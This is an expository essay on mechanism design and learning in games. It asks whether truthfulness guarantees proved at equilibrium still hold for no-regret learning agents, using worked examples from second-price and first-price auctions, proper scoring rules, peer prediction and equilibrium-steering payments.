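# Do incentive guarantees proved at equilibrium hold for agents produced by learning?

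## What incentive compatibility promises and how learning agents differ

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to write rules for auctions, votes, ratings and other collective decisions in which participants know things the rule-writer does not. Its central idea is incentive compatibility, which means that each participant does best by reporting private information truthfully. Proofs of incentive compatibility assume that participants already choose well. In online advertising, however, the participants are often programs that start out choosing badly and improve by adjusting to past payoffs, so the proofs do not automatically apply to them.

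Suppose two advertisers compete for an advertising slot in many thousands of second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each slot is worth 1 to the first advertiser and 0.5 to the second. Each advertiser enters a value into a program, which tries out bids, records the profits and shifts towards the bids that have done well. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied this arrangement in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*. Textbook theory predicts bids of 1 and 0.5 and a price of 0.5, but common learning programs do not generally reach this outcome.

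### Mechanisms and truthful reports

Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and who pays what. Private information is what only the participant knows, such as how much the item is worth to them. A participant's best response is the message with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every participant's message is a best response to the others' messages.

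Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, the original form required truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy, meaning it is optimal for each participant whatever the others do. The weaker Bayes-Nash form requires only that truthful reporting be a best response on average, given the participant's beliefs and assuming the others are truthful.

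Economists had a practical reason to accept the weaker form. Under a scheme due to Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, a village builds a bridge if the reported benefits exceed the cost, and charges each villager the cost minus everyone else's reported benefits. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, but the charges generally don't add up to the cost of the bridge. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by requiring honesty to be optimal only in the Bayes-Nash sense, which means it is the best policy only for a villager who expects the others to be honest.

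Neither form rules out other equilibria. Conventional double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices, have many equilibria, some with very little trade, according to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007). These other equilibria may be a minor worry when participants can reason their way to the truthful one, but they matter much more when participants learn by trial and error from one round to the next.

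### The second-price auction and its ties

Garg's lecture notes, *Networks and Markets*, give a short argument for truthful bidding in a second-price auction. Let v be the bidder's value and B the highest rival bid. A bidder who bids above B wins and pays B, for a profit of v − B, while one who bids below B earns nothing. The bid therefore determines whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay, and bidding v wins exactly when winning is profitable.

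For the advertiser with value 0.5, the profits from four possible bids look like this:

| Own bid | Rival bids 0.2 | Rival bids 0.4 | Rival bids 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (truthful) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

In every column of the table, bidding truthfully earns at least as much as any other bid, and each other bid earns less in at least one column. Economists call such a strategy weakly dominant, though it may often only tie with the alternatives. When the stronger advertiser bids its true value of 1, the weaker one earns zero whether it bids 0, 0.3 or 0.5. The stronger advertiser also has many equally good bids, since against a bid of 0.5, every higher bid wins the slot at the same price. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024 paper) gives an example where the low-value bidder gets no signal about its bid and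 so bids at random between zero and its value.

Ties also create the unwanted equilibria. Suppose the stronger advertiser bids 0.8 and the weaker one bids 0. The stronger advertiser wins and pays nothing. The weaker one could win only by bidding above 0.8, and would then pay 0.8 for something worth 0.5 to it. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so this is also an equilibrium, and the seller earns no revenue. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) points out that truthful bidding is only one of many Nash equilibria of this auction.

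*Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) proposed a stricter standard, under which truth-telling must be a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium must produce the intended outcome. It proved that a mechanism can meet this standard only if, among other conditions, nobody can change the outcome without changing their own payoff. The second-price auction fails this condition because a losing bidder who lowers a bid from 0.5 to 0.1 can save the winner 0.4 without affecting their own payoff. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom, 2003) found that human subjects played the dominant strategy at clearly different rates in a mechanism with many Nash equilibria and in one with a single equilibrium.

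The opposite case is a strict equilibrium, in which every unilateral deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, so a learner that deviates can learn from the drop. *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics* formalizes this connection for agents who shift step by step towards better responses. It shows that a mechanism can bring such agents to the intended outcome and keep them there under the same conditions that characterize implementation in strict Nash equilibria.

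### Paying for a forecast

A scoring rule has a single participant, a forecaster, so no rival's behaviour complicates the incentive. The forecaster states a probability q that some event will happen. The event then happens (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), and the Brier score charges a penalty of (Y − q)². A forecaster who really believes the probability is p expects to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

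The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only at q = p. So the honest report is the unique best one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if an honest forecast achieves the best expected score and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. (Some authors treat the score as a reward to maximize and others as a penalty to minimize; *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes both conventions as established, with most recent work preferring penalties.)

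The Brier score makes honest reporting optimal because it squares the error. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists it beside the absolute loss |Y − q|, which looks just as reasonable but can reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected absolute loss of 0.42 if they report 0.7, but only 0.30 if they report 1. Under the Brier score, the honest report has the lower expected loss, 0.21 compared with 0.30.

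The Brier incentive is strict, but it is weak close to the truth. Reporting 0.65 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty, while the penalty on any one event is about 0.1 or 0.4. This doesn't matter to a forecaster who can calculate the best report, but one who has to find it by trial and error must detect a difference of 0.0025 under noise roughly a hundred times larger.

### Paying for a report nobody can check

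Sometimes there is no later event to check a report against, as with product reviews or peer grading. Peer prediction instead pays each reporter according to how their report relates to someone else's. Paying simply for agreement would not work, as an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows. A product is good or bad with equal probability. A reviewer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. After a bad experience, a reviewer should still put the chance that the next reviewer has a good one at 0.54, so a reviewer paid for matching would hide the bad experience.

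Their remedy is for the system's operator to turn each reviewer's report into a forecast of the next reviewer's report and score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast of 0.54 that the next review is good, and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 0.71. Under the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, a reviewer with a bad experience expects −0.69 from honesty and −0.75 from lying. Honesty is a strict equilibrium under this scheme. Miller and colleagues note that honesty would still be an equilibrium without payments, because nobody would gain by lying, but so would every other pattern of reports.

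Making honesty a strict equilibrium does not rule out other strict equilibria with higher rewards. If every reviewer says "good" regardless of experience, each receives the logarithm of 0.71, about −0.34, and a reviewer who alone switches to "bad" receives about −0.62. Always saying "good" is therefore also a strict equilibrium, and its reward is higher than the average of about −0.63 under universal honesty. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) aimed to fix this by choosing the scoring rule and slightly modifying the scheme so that truth-telling gives a higher reward than any other equilibrium.

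Later designs use several tasks. One is the Correlated Agreement mechanism, the main case in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022). Two people label a stream of items 0 or 1. Each receives 1 for matching the other's label on the current item and loses 1 if the same label matches the other's label on the previous item. Suppose the two see the same signal 80% of the time and both signals are equally common. Honest labels earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 a round on average. Labelling everything 1 earns nothing on average, because the bonus and the deduction cancel. But if both people flip every label, they also earn 0.3, and no mechanism can distinguish this from honesty using the labels alone. Feng and colleagues therefore define truthful convergence as both learners ending at truth-telling or both ending at flipped reports.

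### What a learner does instead

The usual yardstick for a learner is regret, which compares what it earned with what the best single action would have earned. Write u_t(a) for the payoff that action a would have brought in round t, with the other participants' actions as they actually were, and a_t for the action the learner took. Over T rounds,

Regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a) − Σ u_t(a_t).

Suppose the advertiser with value 1 bids 0.3 three times while the rival bids 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The advertiser wins once and earns 0.8. A constant bid of 1 would have won all three auctions and earned 1.9, so the regret is 1.1. A constant bid of 0.6 would also have earned 1.9, so a program that bid 0.6 every time would have no regret, even though it never bid its value.

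A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round tends to zero whatever its rivals do. Standard algorithms keep total regret over T rounds to the order of √T, so the average shrinks like 1/√T. Regret is calculated with the rivals' past bids held fixed, although the rivals might have reacted to a different bid.

No-swap-regret learners satisfy a stricter test. Looking back, they also could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, for instance every bid of 0.46 with a bid of 0.47. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example of play with no ordinary regret but high swap regret. Two bidders, each with value 1, compete in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. They always bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 equally often, and a coin toss breaks the tie. Each earns about 0.27 a round. No constant bid does better, since the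 best one, 0.47, earns 0.265. But a bidder who went one cent above each of their own bids would win every time and earn about 0.53.

Two algorithms can both have no regret and still behave differently, so proofs often assume something about how the learner chooses. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call a learner mean-based if it rarely picks an action whose cumulative payoff is clearly below another's. If one action trails another by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most γ, and γ goes to zero as T grows. With 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, an action more than 100 units behind has at most a 1% chance of being played. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) describes this as playing, with high probability, an action that has done approximately best so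 far. The definition does not restrict how the learner chooses among actions that have earned the same.

Multiplicative weights is the standard mean-based algorithm. It gives each action a weight, starting at 1. After every round it multiplies the weight of action a by e^(η·r), where r is the payoff that a earned or would have earned and η is a small step size. It then plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. Since the multiplications accumulate, the probability of action a is

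e^(η·R_a) / Σ_b e^(η·R_b),

with R_a the cumulative payoff of a. At η = 0.1, a lead of 10 makes an action about 2.7 times as likely as its competitor, and a lead of 50 makes it about 150 times as likely. If two actions always earn the same, their odds never move. This version needs to know what every action would have earned. A relative called EXP3 works from the payoff of the chosen action alone.

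Developers train language models from rewards by a different method, policy gradient. The model samples a few answers, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the training step adjusts the model's parameters to make each answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, often the average. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two become more likely and the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, none differs from the average, so the parameters don't change. The method keeps no running total for each possible answer, and an answer the model never samples contributes nothing to the adjustment. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute, adds that reinforcement learning can alter an AI system's utility function, which most economic models take as given.

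### From a comparison of payoffs to a path of play

Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires that, for every value v and every set of rival reports, the truthful report earns at least as much as any false report. The Bayes-Nash version requires the same of expected payoffs when everyone else is truthful. Both conditions compare payoffs at a given point, and neither describes how a learner that starts elsewhere changes its behavior in response to the payoffs it receives. Feng and colleagues make this criticism of peer prediction, calling equilibrium "a static notion" that leaves out how independent agents come to play it.

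A dominant strategy narrows the gap, because telling the truth is never a mistake, even while rivals are still experimenting. Someone who always bids their value in a second-price auction has no regret against any opponents. But a bidder can also have no regret without bidding their value, as the constant bid of 0.6 showed. The gap is wider in peer prediction, because early in learning the other reviewer may well report "good" about everything, and an honest report of a bad experience then earns less than a report of "good".

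The first question is whether learning converges. Bids may settle, they may cycle forever while their long-run frequencies settle, or the frequencies themselves may keep drifting. Stable frequencies can be enough for a seller who cares about average revenue, but not for anyone who plans to use the final trained program.

Incentive compatibility does not guarantee that learning agents will converge to truthful reports. Two bidding programs can settle on bids that give the ad slot to the right advertiser at the wrong price, and two labellers can settle on labelling every item 1.

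Even a learner that comes to act truthfully under fixed rules may be exploited by someone who knows how it learns. Braverman and colleagues consider a seller facing a single learning buyer. If the seller posts the same price in every round, any no-regret buyer eventually buys when the item is worth more than the price and declines when it is worth less, as a fully rational buyer would. But if the seller varies the terms over time to suit the buyer's learning rule, a mean-based buyer can end up paying almost the full value of what it buys.

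## What learning is proved to reach in games

A platform that runs auctions or peer reviews rarely knows which learning algorithms its participants use, so the most general theorems assume only that each participant's regret is low. If every player in a repeated game has no regret, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint distributions of actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. If every player also has no swap regret, the frequencies approach the smaller set of correlated equilibria, where no player gains even by following a rule such as bidding 0.47 whenever they would have bid 0.46.

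The proof uses the frequency of each combination of actions over T rounds as a probability distribution. Under that distribution, a player's expected gain from switching to a fixed action equals the average gain per round the player would have made by always playing that action. This is at most the player's average regret, so as average regret goes to zero, so does the possible gain. The same argument with swap regret gives correlated equilibria.

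Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is false. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomize independently, whereas learners respond to a shared history, so their actions can stay correlated indefinitely. A guarantee that holds at every coarse correlated equilibrium also holds for all no-regret learners, but extending one that holds only at Nash equilibria, or only at the truthful equilibrium, requires a further argument about how the learners behave.

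### How low the price can go

The gap can be expensive for a seller. In Kolumbus and Nisan's first-price auction from the previous section, two bidders with value 1 always bid the same amount as each other, choosing 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often, and each earns 0.271 a round on average. The table shows what a bidder would earn by making the same bid every round instead.

| Fixed bid | Chance of winning | Profit from a win | Average profit |
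|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 25% | 0.99 | 0.248 |
| 0.47 | 50% | 0.53 | 0.265 |
| 0.65 | 75% | 0.35 | 0.263 |
| 0.74 | 100% | 0.26 | 0.260 |

Other fixed bids do worse. A bid of 0.55 wins no more often than a bid of 0.47 but costs more, and a bid of exactly 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 ties where one more cent would win. Neither bidder has regret, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The seller's average revenue is (0 + 0.46 + 0.64 + 0.73)/4, or about 0.46. At a Nash equilibrium, competition would push the price to about 1.

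Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) showed in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* that revenue can fall to 1 − 2/e of the second-highest value, about 26%, but no lower. In their worst-case example, both bidders value the item at 1 and again bid identical random amounts. The common bid is at most x with probability F(x) = 1/(e(1 − x)), for x from 0 to about 0.63. A bidder who switched to a fixed bid of x would win with probability F(x) and earn 1 − x per win, which averages 1/e, or about 0.37, for any x in that range. With the identical bids, the average price is 0.26 and the bidders share the remaining 0.74 equally, so each also averages 0.37.

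Feldman and colleagues show that correlated equilibria rule out such prices. In every correlated equilibrium, a bidder with the highest value wins and pays at least the second-highest value. Suppose instead that some sales ended below the second-highest value. One of the two bidders with the highest values would win at most half of the cheapest of these sales. That bidder could replace all their low bids with a slightly higher one and win every one of the cheapest sales, paying barely more for each. Since the bidder would gain from this change, the original bids could not have been an equilibrium. If bidders have no swap regret, the seller therefore earns at least the second-highest value in the long run.

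Average revenue may take a very long time to reach its guaranteed level when bidders learn. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, gave the first bound on this time that grows only polynomially with the number of possible bids. If bids are multiples of 1/k and the bidders use a standard no-swap-regret algorithm, average revenue comes within roughly 3/k + ε of the second-highest value after on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds. With bids in cents, k is 100 and k⁵ is ten billion. This is an upper bound, and revenue converged faster in their simulations.

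### Why no rule finds Nash equilibrium everywhere

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled learning rule leads players to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on their own payoffs and on what everyone does, but not on the other players' payoffs. Ordinary no-regret algorithms are uncoupled. This restriction is hard to avoid in mechanism design, because players' payoffs are their private information. Hart and Mas-Colell compare it to Hurwicz's requirement that a mechanism be decentralized.

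One version of the proof uses a game devised by James Jordan, in which three players each choose between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time. A slight change to player 3's payoffs shifts player 1's equilibrium probability of playing the first action to, say, 0.52, while the other players' probabilities stay at 0.5.

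A rule that converges in both games must leave player 1 at rest at 0.52 in the altered game. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule cannot depend on player 3's. So player 1 also stays at 0.52 in the original game when the others are at 0.5, although the equilibrium there is 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the other two players, so none of them directly corrects their own deviation. The eigenvalues of the linear approximation around the equilibrium therefore sum to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell require a kind of stability in which every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible if they sum to zero.

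Despite the theorem, uncoupled rules do converge in some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies. The theorem also covers only smooth, deterministic rules. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium whenever one exists.

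Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the assumption that rules are uncoupled. They studied a two-player game with three actions each, whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop in the space of mixed strategies. They proved that no continuous rule can stand still at every equilibrium and make steady progress towards the loop from everywhere else, because a set that attracts the whole space in this way must have the same basic shape as the space, which has no hole like the loop's. Their earlier preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), extended the result to approximate equilibria. For some games with payoffs between 0 and 1, no such rule exists even when equilibrium is relaxed to let a player gain up to about 0.09 by deviating. A later paper, *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026),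 found a similar obstacle for points where no player can gain, to first order, from a small change in strategy.

A loop of equilibria is unusual, since in almost all games the equilibria are isolated points. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that convergent rules exist for games with isolated equilibria. The simplest picks one equilibrium and moves every player straight towards it, but computing a single step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that this obstacle is general, meaning that if some rule converged in every game and its steps were quick to compute, there would also be a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. They confirmed the conjecture's prediction for two families of rules, but also showed that a common style of proof is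 unlikely to settle it in general.

Learners can still converge in a particular auction or scoring scheme, but a proof that they do has to use some feature of that mechanism or of the learners.

### What happens to dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some alternative earns more whatever the opponents do. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proved that a broad family of learners, including a continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, abandons strictly dominated actions regardless of how the other players behave. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) extended the result to learners that observe their payoffs with noise.

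Under multiplicative weights, an action that always earns less than another by a fixed margin becomes very unlikely to be played. If the margin is at least 0.1 per round, the action's total payoff is at least 100 lower after 1,000 rounds. At a step size of 0.1, its odds relative to the better action have then fallen by a factor of at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Low regret alone does not guarantee that learners avoid dominated actions. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) cites a result by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, even in simple two-player games. Whether an algorithm avoids such actions therefore depends on how it chooses its actions as well as on how much it earns. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) also mentions work by Josef Hofbauer and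 William Sandholm showing that dominated strategies can survive under many rules that do not rely on imitating successful players.

Some actions become dominated only after opponents have given up dominated actions of their own. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (2021) studied how long learners take to eliminate such actions when they see only noisy payoffs from the actions they take. Standard no-regret algorithms and algorithms with no swap regret can both need exponentially many rounds. A modified EXP3 needs only polynomially many when every player uses it, but *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) notes that this algorithm lacks a regret guarantee.

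Weakly dominated actions can remain in play forever. Each cell of the game below lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

For the row player, Top weakly dominates Bottom, because the two tie against Left and Top earns more against Right. For the column player, Left strictly dominates Right. Suppose both players use multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 and start by choosing each action half the time. The column player soon gives up Right, playing it about seven times on average, however long the game lasts. The row player's two actions earn different amounts only in those rounds. Each one multiplies the odds of Top over Bottom by about 1.1, so seven of them roughly double the odds. After that the two actions always tie, so the row player keeps choosing Bottom about a third of the time.

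The row player loses nothing whichever of the tied actions it picks, so its regret still vanishes, but the choice may matter to others. In a second-price auction, the losing bid sets the price, so the seller can receive less from bidders using multiplicative weights than from truthful bidders.

Kolumbus and Nisan showed that if mean-based learners in a two-player game settle on stable long-run frequencies, no action still in use is weakly dominated against the opponent's actions still in use. If one were, the better action's lead in total payoff would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and a mean-based learner would drop the worse action. In the game above, Bottom can survive despite being weakly dominated because Right has fallen out of use.

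The same test shows that mean-based learners cannot settle on the four pairs of bids in the first-price auction. A bid of 0 earns 0.5 on average against a rival bid of 0, while a bid of 0.01 earns 0.99. Neither earns anything against the other three rival bids, so the lead of 0.01 over 0 keeps growing until the learners stop bidding 0. Other no-regret algorithms can sustain the pattern, but Kolumbus and Nisan's example is contrived. Its programs follow a prearranged schedule of bids, and each switches to ordinary learning if the other departs from the schedule.

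### Which equilibria attract learners

Learners cannot get stuck on ties at a strict equilibrium, because each player has a single best action. Giannou and colleagues studied strict equilibria for follow the regularized leader, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights and EXP3. These algorithms choose the mix of actions with the highest cumulative payoff after subtracting a penalty that discourages early commitment.

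Learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired. Near the equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action earns more than the alternatives, so its lead over them tends to grow. Convergence is not certain, because a run of misleading payoffs can drive the players away before the lead is large enough.

Mixed equilibria, in which at least one player randomizes, do not attract nearby learners. A player is willing to randomize only between actions that earn the same on average. But the payoffs of those actions usually differ in any single round, and each difference shifts the mix, so play cannot stay arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. In games without accidental ties in payoffs, an equilibrium therefore attracts nearby learners if and only if it is strict. Giannou and colleagues found that this holds whether learners see what every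 action would have earned or only their own payoffs.

In the small game above, Top and Left form an equilibrium that is pure but not strict. If both players start with a 10% chance of choosing their other action, the row player ends up choosing Bottom about 9% of the time, so play stays near the equilibrium but does not return to it.

In Miller and colleagues' peer prediction scheme for product reviews, honesty is a strict equilibrium, but so is calling every product good. Because both are strict, learners who start close to either one converge to it, so the outcome depends on where they start.

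*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) considers a weaker kind of stability, in which a mixed equilibrium keeps nearby play close without drawing it in. In its two-by-two examples, an equilibrium is stable in this sense exactly when no other outcome would make both players better off. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) allows learning rules to carry additional internal variables, but constructs two games for which no single rule of the kind it considers can strongly stabilize the mixed equilibria of both.

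### Welfare without convergence

Some guarantees hold even when nobody can predict how learners will end up playing. Tim Roughgarden's smoothness method proves that an outcome is reasonably efficient by considering one well-chosen deviation for each player. A no-regret learner could not have earned much more from any fixed deviation, so the proof covers learners as well as players in equilibrium. Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos adapted the method to auctions in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012). A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if, whatever the players are currently doing, the payoffs from their deviations add up to at least λ times the best possible welfare minus μ times current revenue. Welfare here is the item's value to whoever receives it.

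In a first-price auction, no-regret bidders achieve at least half of the best possible welfare on average, up to a vanishing error. To see why, let v be the highest value and p the winning price, and consider what the bidder with value v would earn by always bidding v/2. If p is below v/2, this bid wins and earns v/2. If p is v/2 or more, the bid might lose and earn nothing, but v/2 − p is then at most zero. The bid therefore earns at least v/2 − p in both cases, and a no-regret bidder earns at least that much on average, up to a vanishing error. The other bidders do not lose money in the long run, because they could always have bid 0. Adding the seller's revenue p gives average total welfare of at least v/2, up to the same kind of error. Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that the auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth, which raises the guarantee from 50% to about 63% of the best possible welfare.

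For a single item, earlier work showed that 63% is the exact worst case when bidders may bid above their values. Feldman and colleagues showed that the guarantee improves to about 81% when they may not overbid. At Nash and correlated equilibria with known values, the item always goes to a bidder with the highest value.

Welfare bounds do not guarantee the seller's revenue. In the four-pair example, both bidders value the item equally, so welfare is maximal in every round, but the seller receives less than half the competitive price. For second-price auctions, welfare bounds also require that nobody overbids. If one bidder has value 1 and bids 0 while the other has value 0.5 and bids 1.1, neither has any regret, but the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

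If bidders have independent private values, the equilibrium guarantee for first-price auctions rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86%. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) proved that, for a fixed number of bidders, welfare is at most slightly below this level when regret is low enough. The paper measures regret against fixed strategies of the rivals, and its proof recovers an exact equilibrium as regret goes to zero. The result therefore covers strategies close to equilibrium, but correlated play, such as the four-pair example, may not be close to one.

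Worst-case bounds can also be too pessimistic about learners. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) examines congestion games, in which players choose between shared routes or resources. In standard examples, even a small disturbance moves learners away from the bad equilibria that determine the bound.

### Mechanisms for players who adapt

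A designer can also choose the rules with learners in mind. Under secure implementation, the stricter standard that Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato proposed, the outcome stays the same if one learner switches between tied reports while the others keep theirs fixed. The standard excludes bad Nash equilibria but not bad coarse correlated equilibria, so its guarantee does not cover every no-regret learner.

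In a supermodular mechanism, when one player raises their action, the others want to raise theirs too. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that play by a wide class of adaptive players in such games ends up between the lowest and highest equilibria. Play therefore converges to a single equilibrium if the designer can make these two coincide, but the theorem leaves a wide range of possible outcomes if they are far apart.

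William Sandholm's evolutionary implementation uses prices that change with behaviour. Suppose drivers choose between a side road that always takes an hour and a highway that takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. Without a toll, everyone takes the highway, and the average trip is an hour. A toll equal to the delay each driver adds for the others, worth x hours here, raises the highway's total cost to the equivalent of 2x hours. Drivers who keep moving to the cheaper road end up split evenly, and the average trip falls to 45 minutes. The planner needs to know how traffic affects delays but does not have to ask the drivers anything. The scheme produces efficient behaviour rather than truthful reports.

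Payments can also steer learners to a chosen equilibrium. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) consider a mediator who watches a repeated game and can pay the players but not fine them. The mediator picks a pure Nash equilibrium as the target. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a player who takes their target action receives an extra 1 whenever another player doesn't take theirs, which covers any loss from sticking to the target. This makes the target action weakly dominant and costs the mediator nothing once everyone plays the target, as Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004. But no-regret learners may keep playing other actions that pay equally well, so Zhang and colleagues add a small bonus α for the target action.

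With the bonus, the target action earns at least α more than any other in every round. A learner who strays from it in a fraction δ of rounds therefore has average regret of at least αδ. A smaller bonus saves money but lets learners stray more often. If regret grows like √T, the bonus that best balances the two in the proof makes both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like 1/T^(1/4). For two players with regret of exactly √T, the bound on each is about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.018 after ten billion.

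Although the average payment vanishes, the total has to keep growing. If the total budget were fixed, players could stay at a different equilibrium, collecting whatever the mediator offered to make them leave, until the money ran out. Their regret would still be of order √T. Steering is also harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make. A fixed cap on each payment is then too low for some games. To reach a mixed equilibrium, the mediator may also have to advise players how to play.

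The mediator in these proofs knows everyone's payoffs, while a mechanism designer usually does not. To pay a bonus for truthful bids, an auctioneer would already need to know each bidder's value, which the bids are meant to reveal. Two later papers relax this assumption. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) uses payments and signals to infer no-regret players' payoffs from their behaviour, and a mediator could then use those payoffs for steering. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies very large populations where the mediator does not know how actions change the situation the players face. In one of its settings, the players' only reward is the mediator's payments, and the mediator pays them to explore until it can estimate the missing information.

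## Proofs about truthful auctions with learning bidders

Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, but bidders using multiplicative weights do not necessarily learn to do it. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for a repeated auction between two bidders with fixed values v and w, where v is larger. Bids are multiples of a small unit, and neither bidder bids above its value. In the long run, the high bidder spreads its bids evenly above w and up to v, while the low bidder keeps using every bid from 0 to w. The high bidder always wins, but the average price stays below w, the price that truthful bids would produce. In a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the average price was about 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the seller lost almost half the revenue.

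### Why the low bidder stops learning

Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5 and bids are in cents. The low bidder starts by choosing equally among its 51 possible bids. Bidding 0.50 always earns it at least as much as any other bid, so the probability of that bid never falls below 1/51, or about 2%. When the low bidder bids 0.50, the high bidder would earn 0.50 from any bid of 0.51 or more and nothing from a bid below 0.50. The high bidder's bids below 0.50 therefore fall behind by at least about 0.01 a round on average. At a step size of 0.1, their odds relative to a bid of 0.51 shrink by a factor of at least about 2.7 every thousand rounds or so.

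Because these odds shrink geometrically, the high bidder makes only a limited number of low bids, however long the auctions continue. The low bidder learns only from those rounds. Once the high bidder always bids above 0.50, every bid earns the low bidder zero, so its mix of bids stops changing before it settles on 0.50.

The low bidder's frozen mix leans slightly towards higher bids, because those bids won more of the few early auctions it could win. The average price in the simulation was therefore 0.27, compared with 0.25 for an even spread of bids. The high bidder's bids above 0.50 all win at the same price, so they stay equally likely.

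Kolumbus and Nisan got similar results when they simulated follow the perturbed leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to each action's cumulative payoff and picks the action with the highest total. They also found the pattern in a generalized second-price auction, which sells several advertising slots at once. For mean-based learners as a class, they proved only that the high bidder always wins if the long-run frequencies of bids settle.

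### What users should tell their programs

The low price gives users a reason to misreport their values to their own programs. Suppose an advertiser with value 0.4 faces a rival's program bidding for someone with value 0.5. If the advertiser enters 0.4, its program always loses in the long run and the advertiser earns nothing. If the advertiser enters 1, its program becomes the high bidder and wins at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. The slot then goes to the advertiser who values it less.

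Entering an even higher value increases the profit. The program then has more winning bids to choose from at the start, so it makes fewer low bids, and the rival's mix of bids stays closer to an even spread. As the entered value grows, the average price approaches half the value the rival's user entered. Exaggerating is therefore profitable for anyone whose true value is more than about half of what the rival's user entered.

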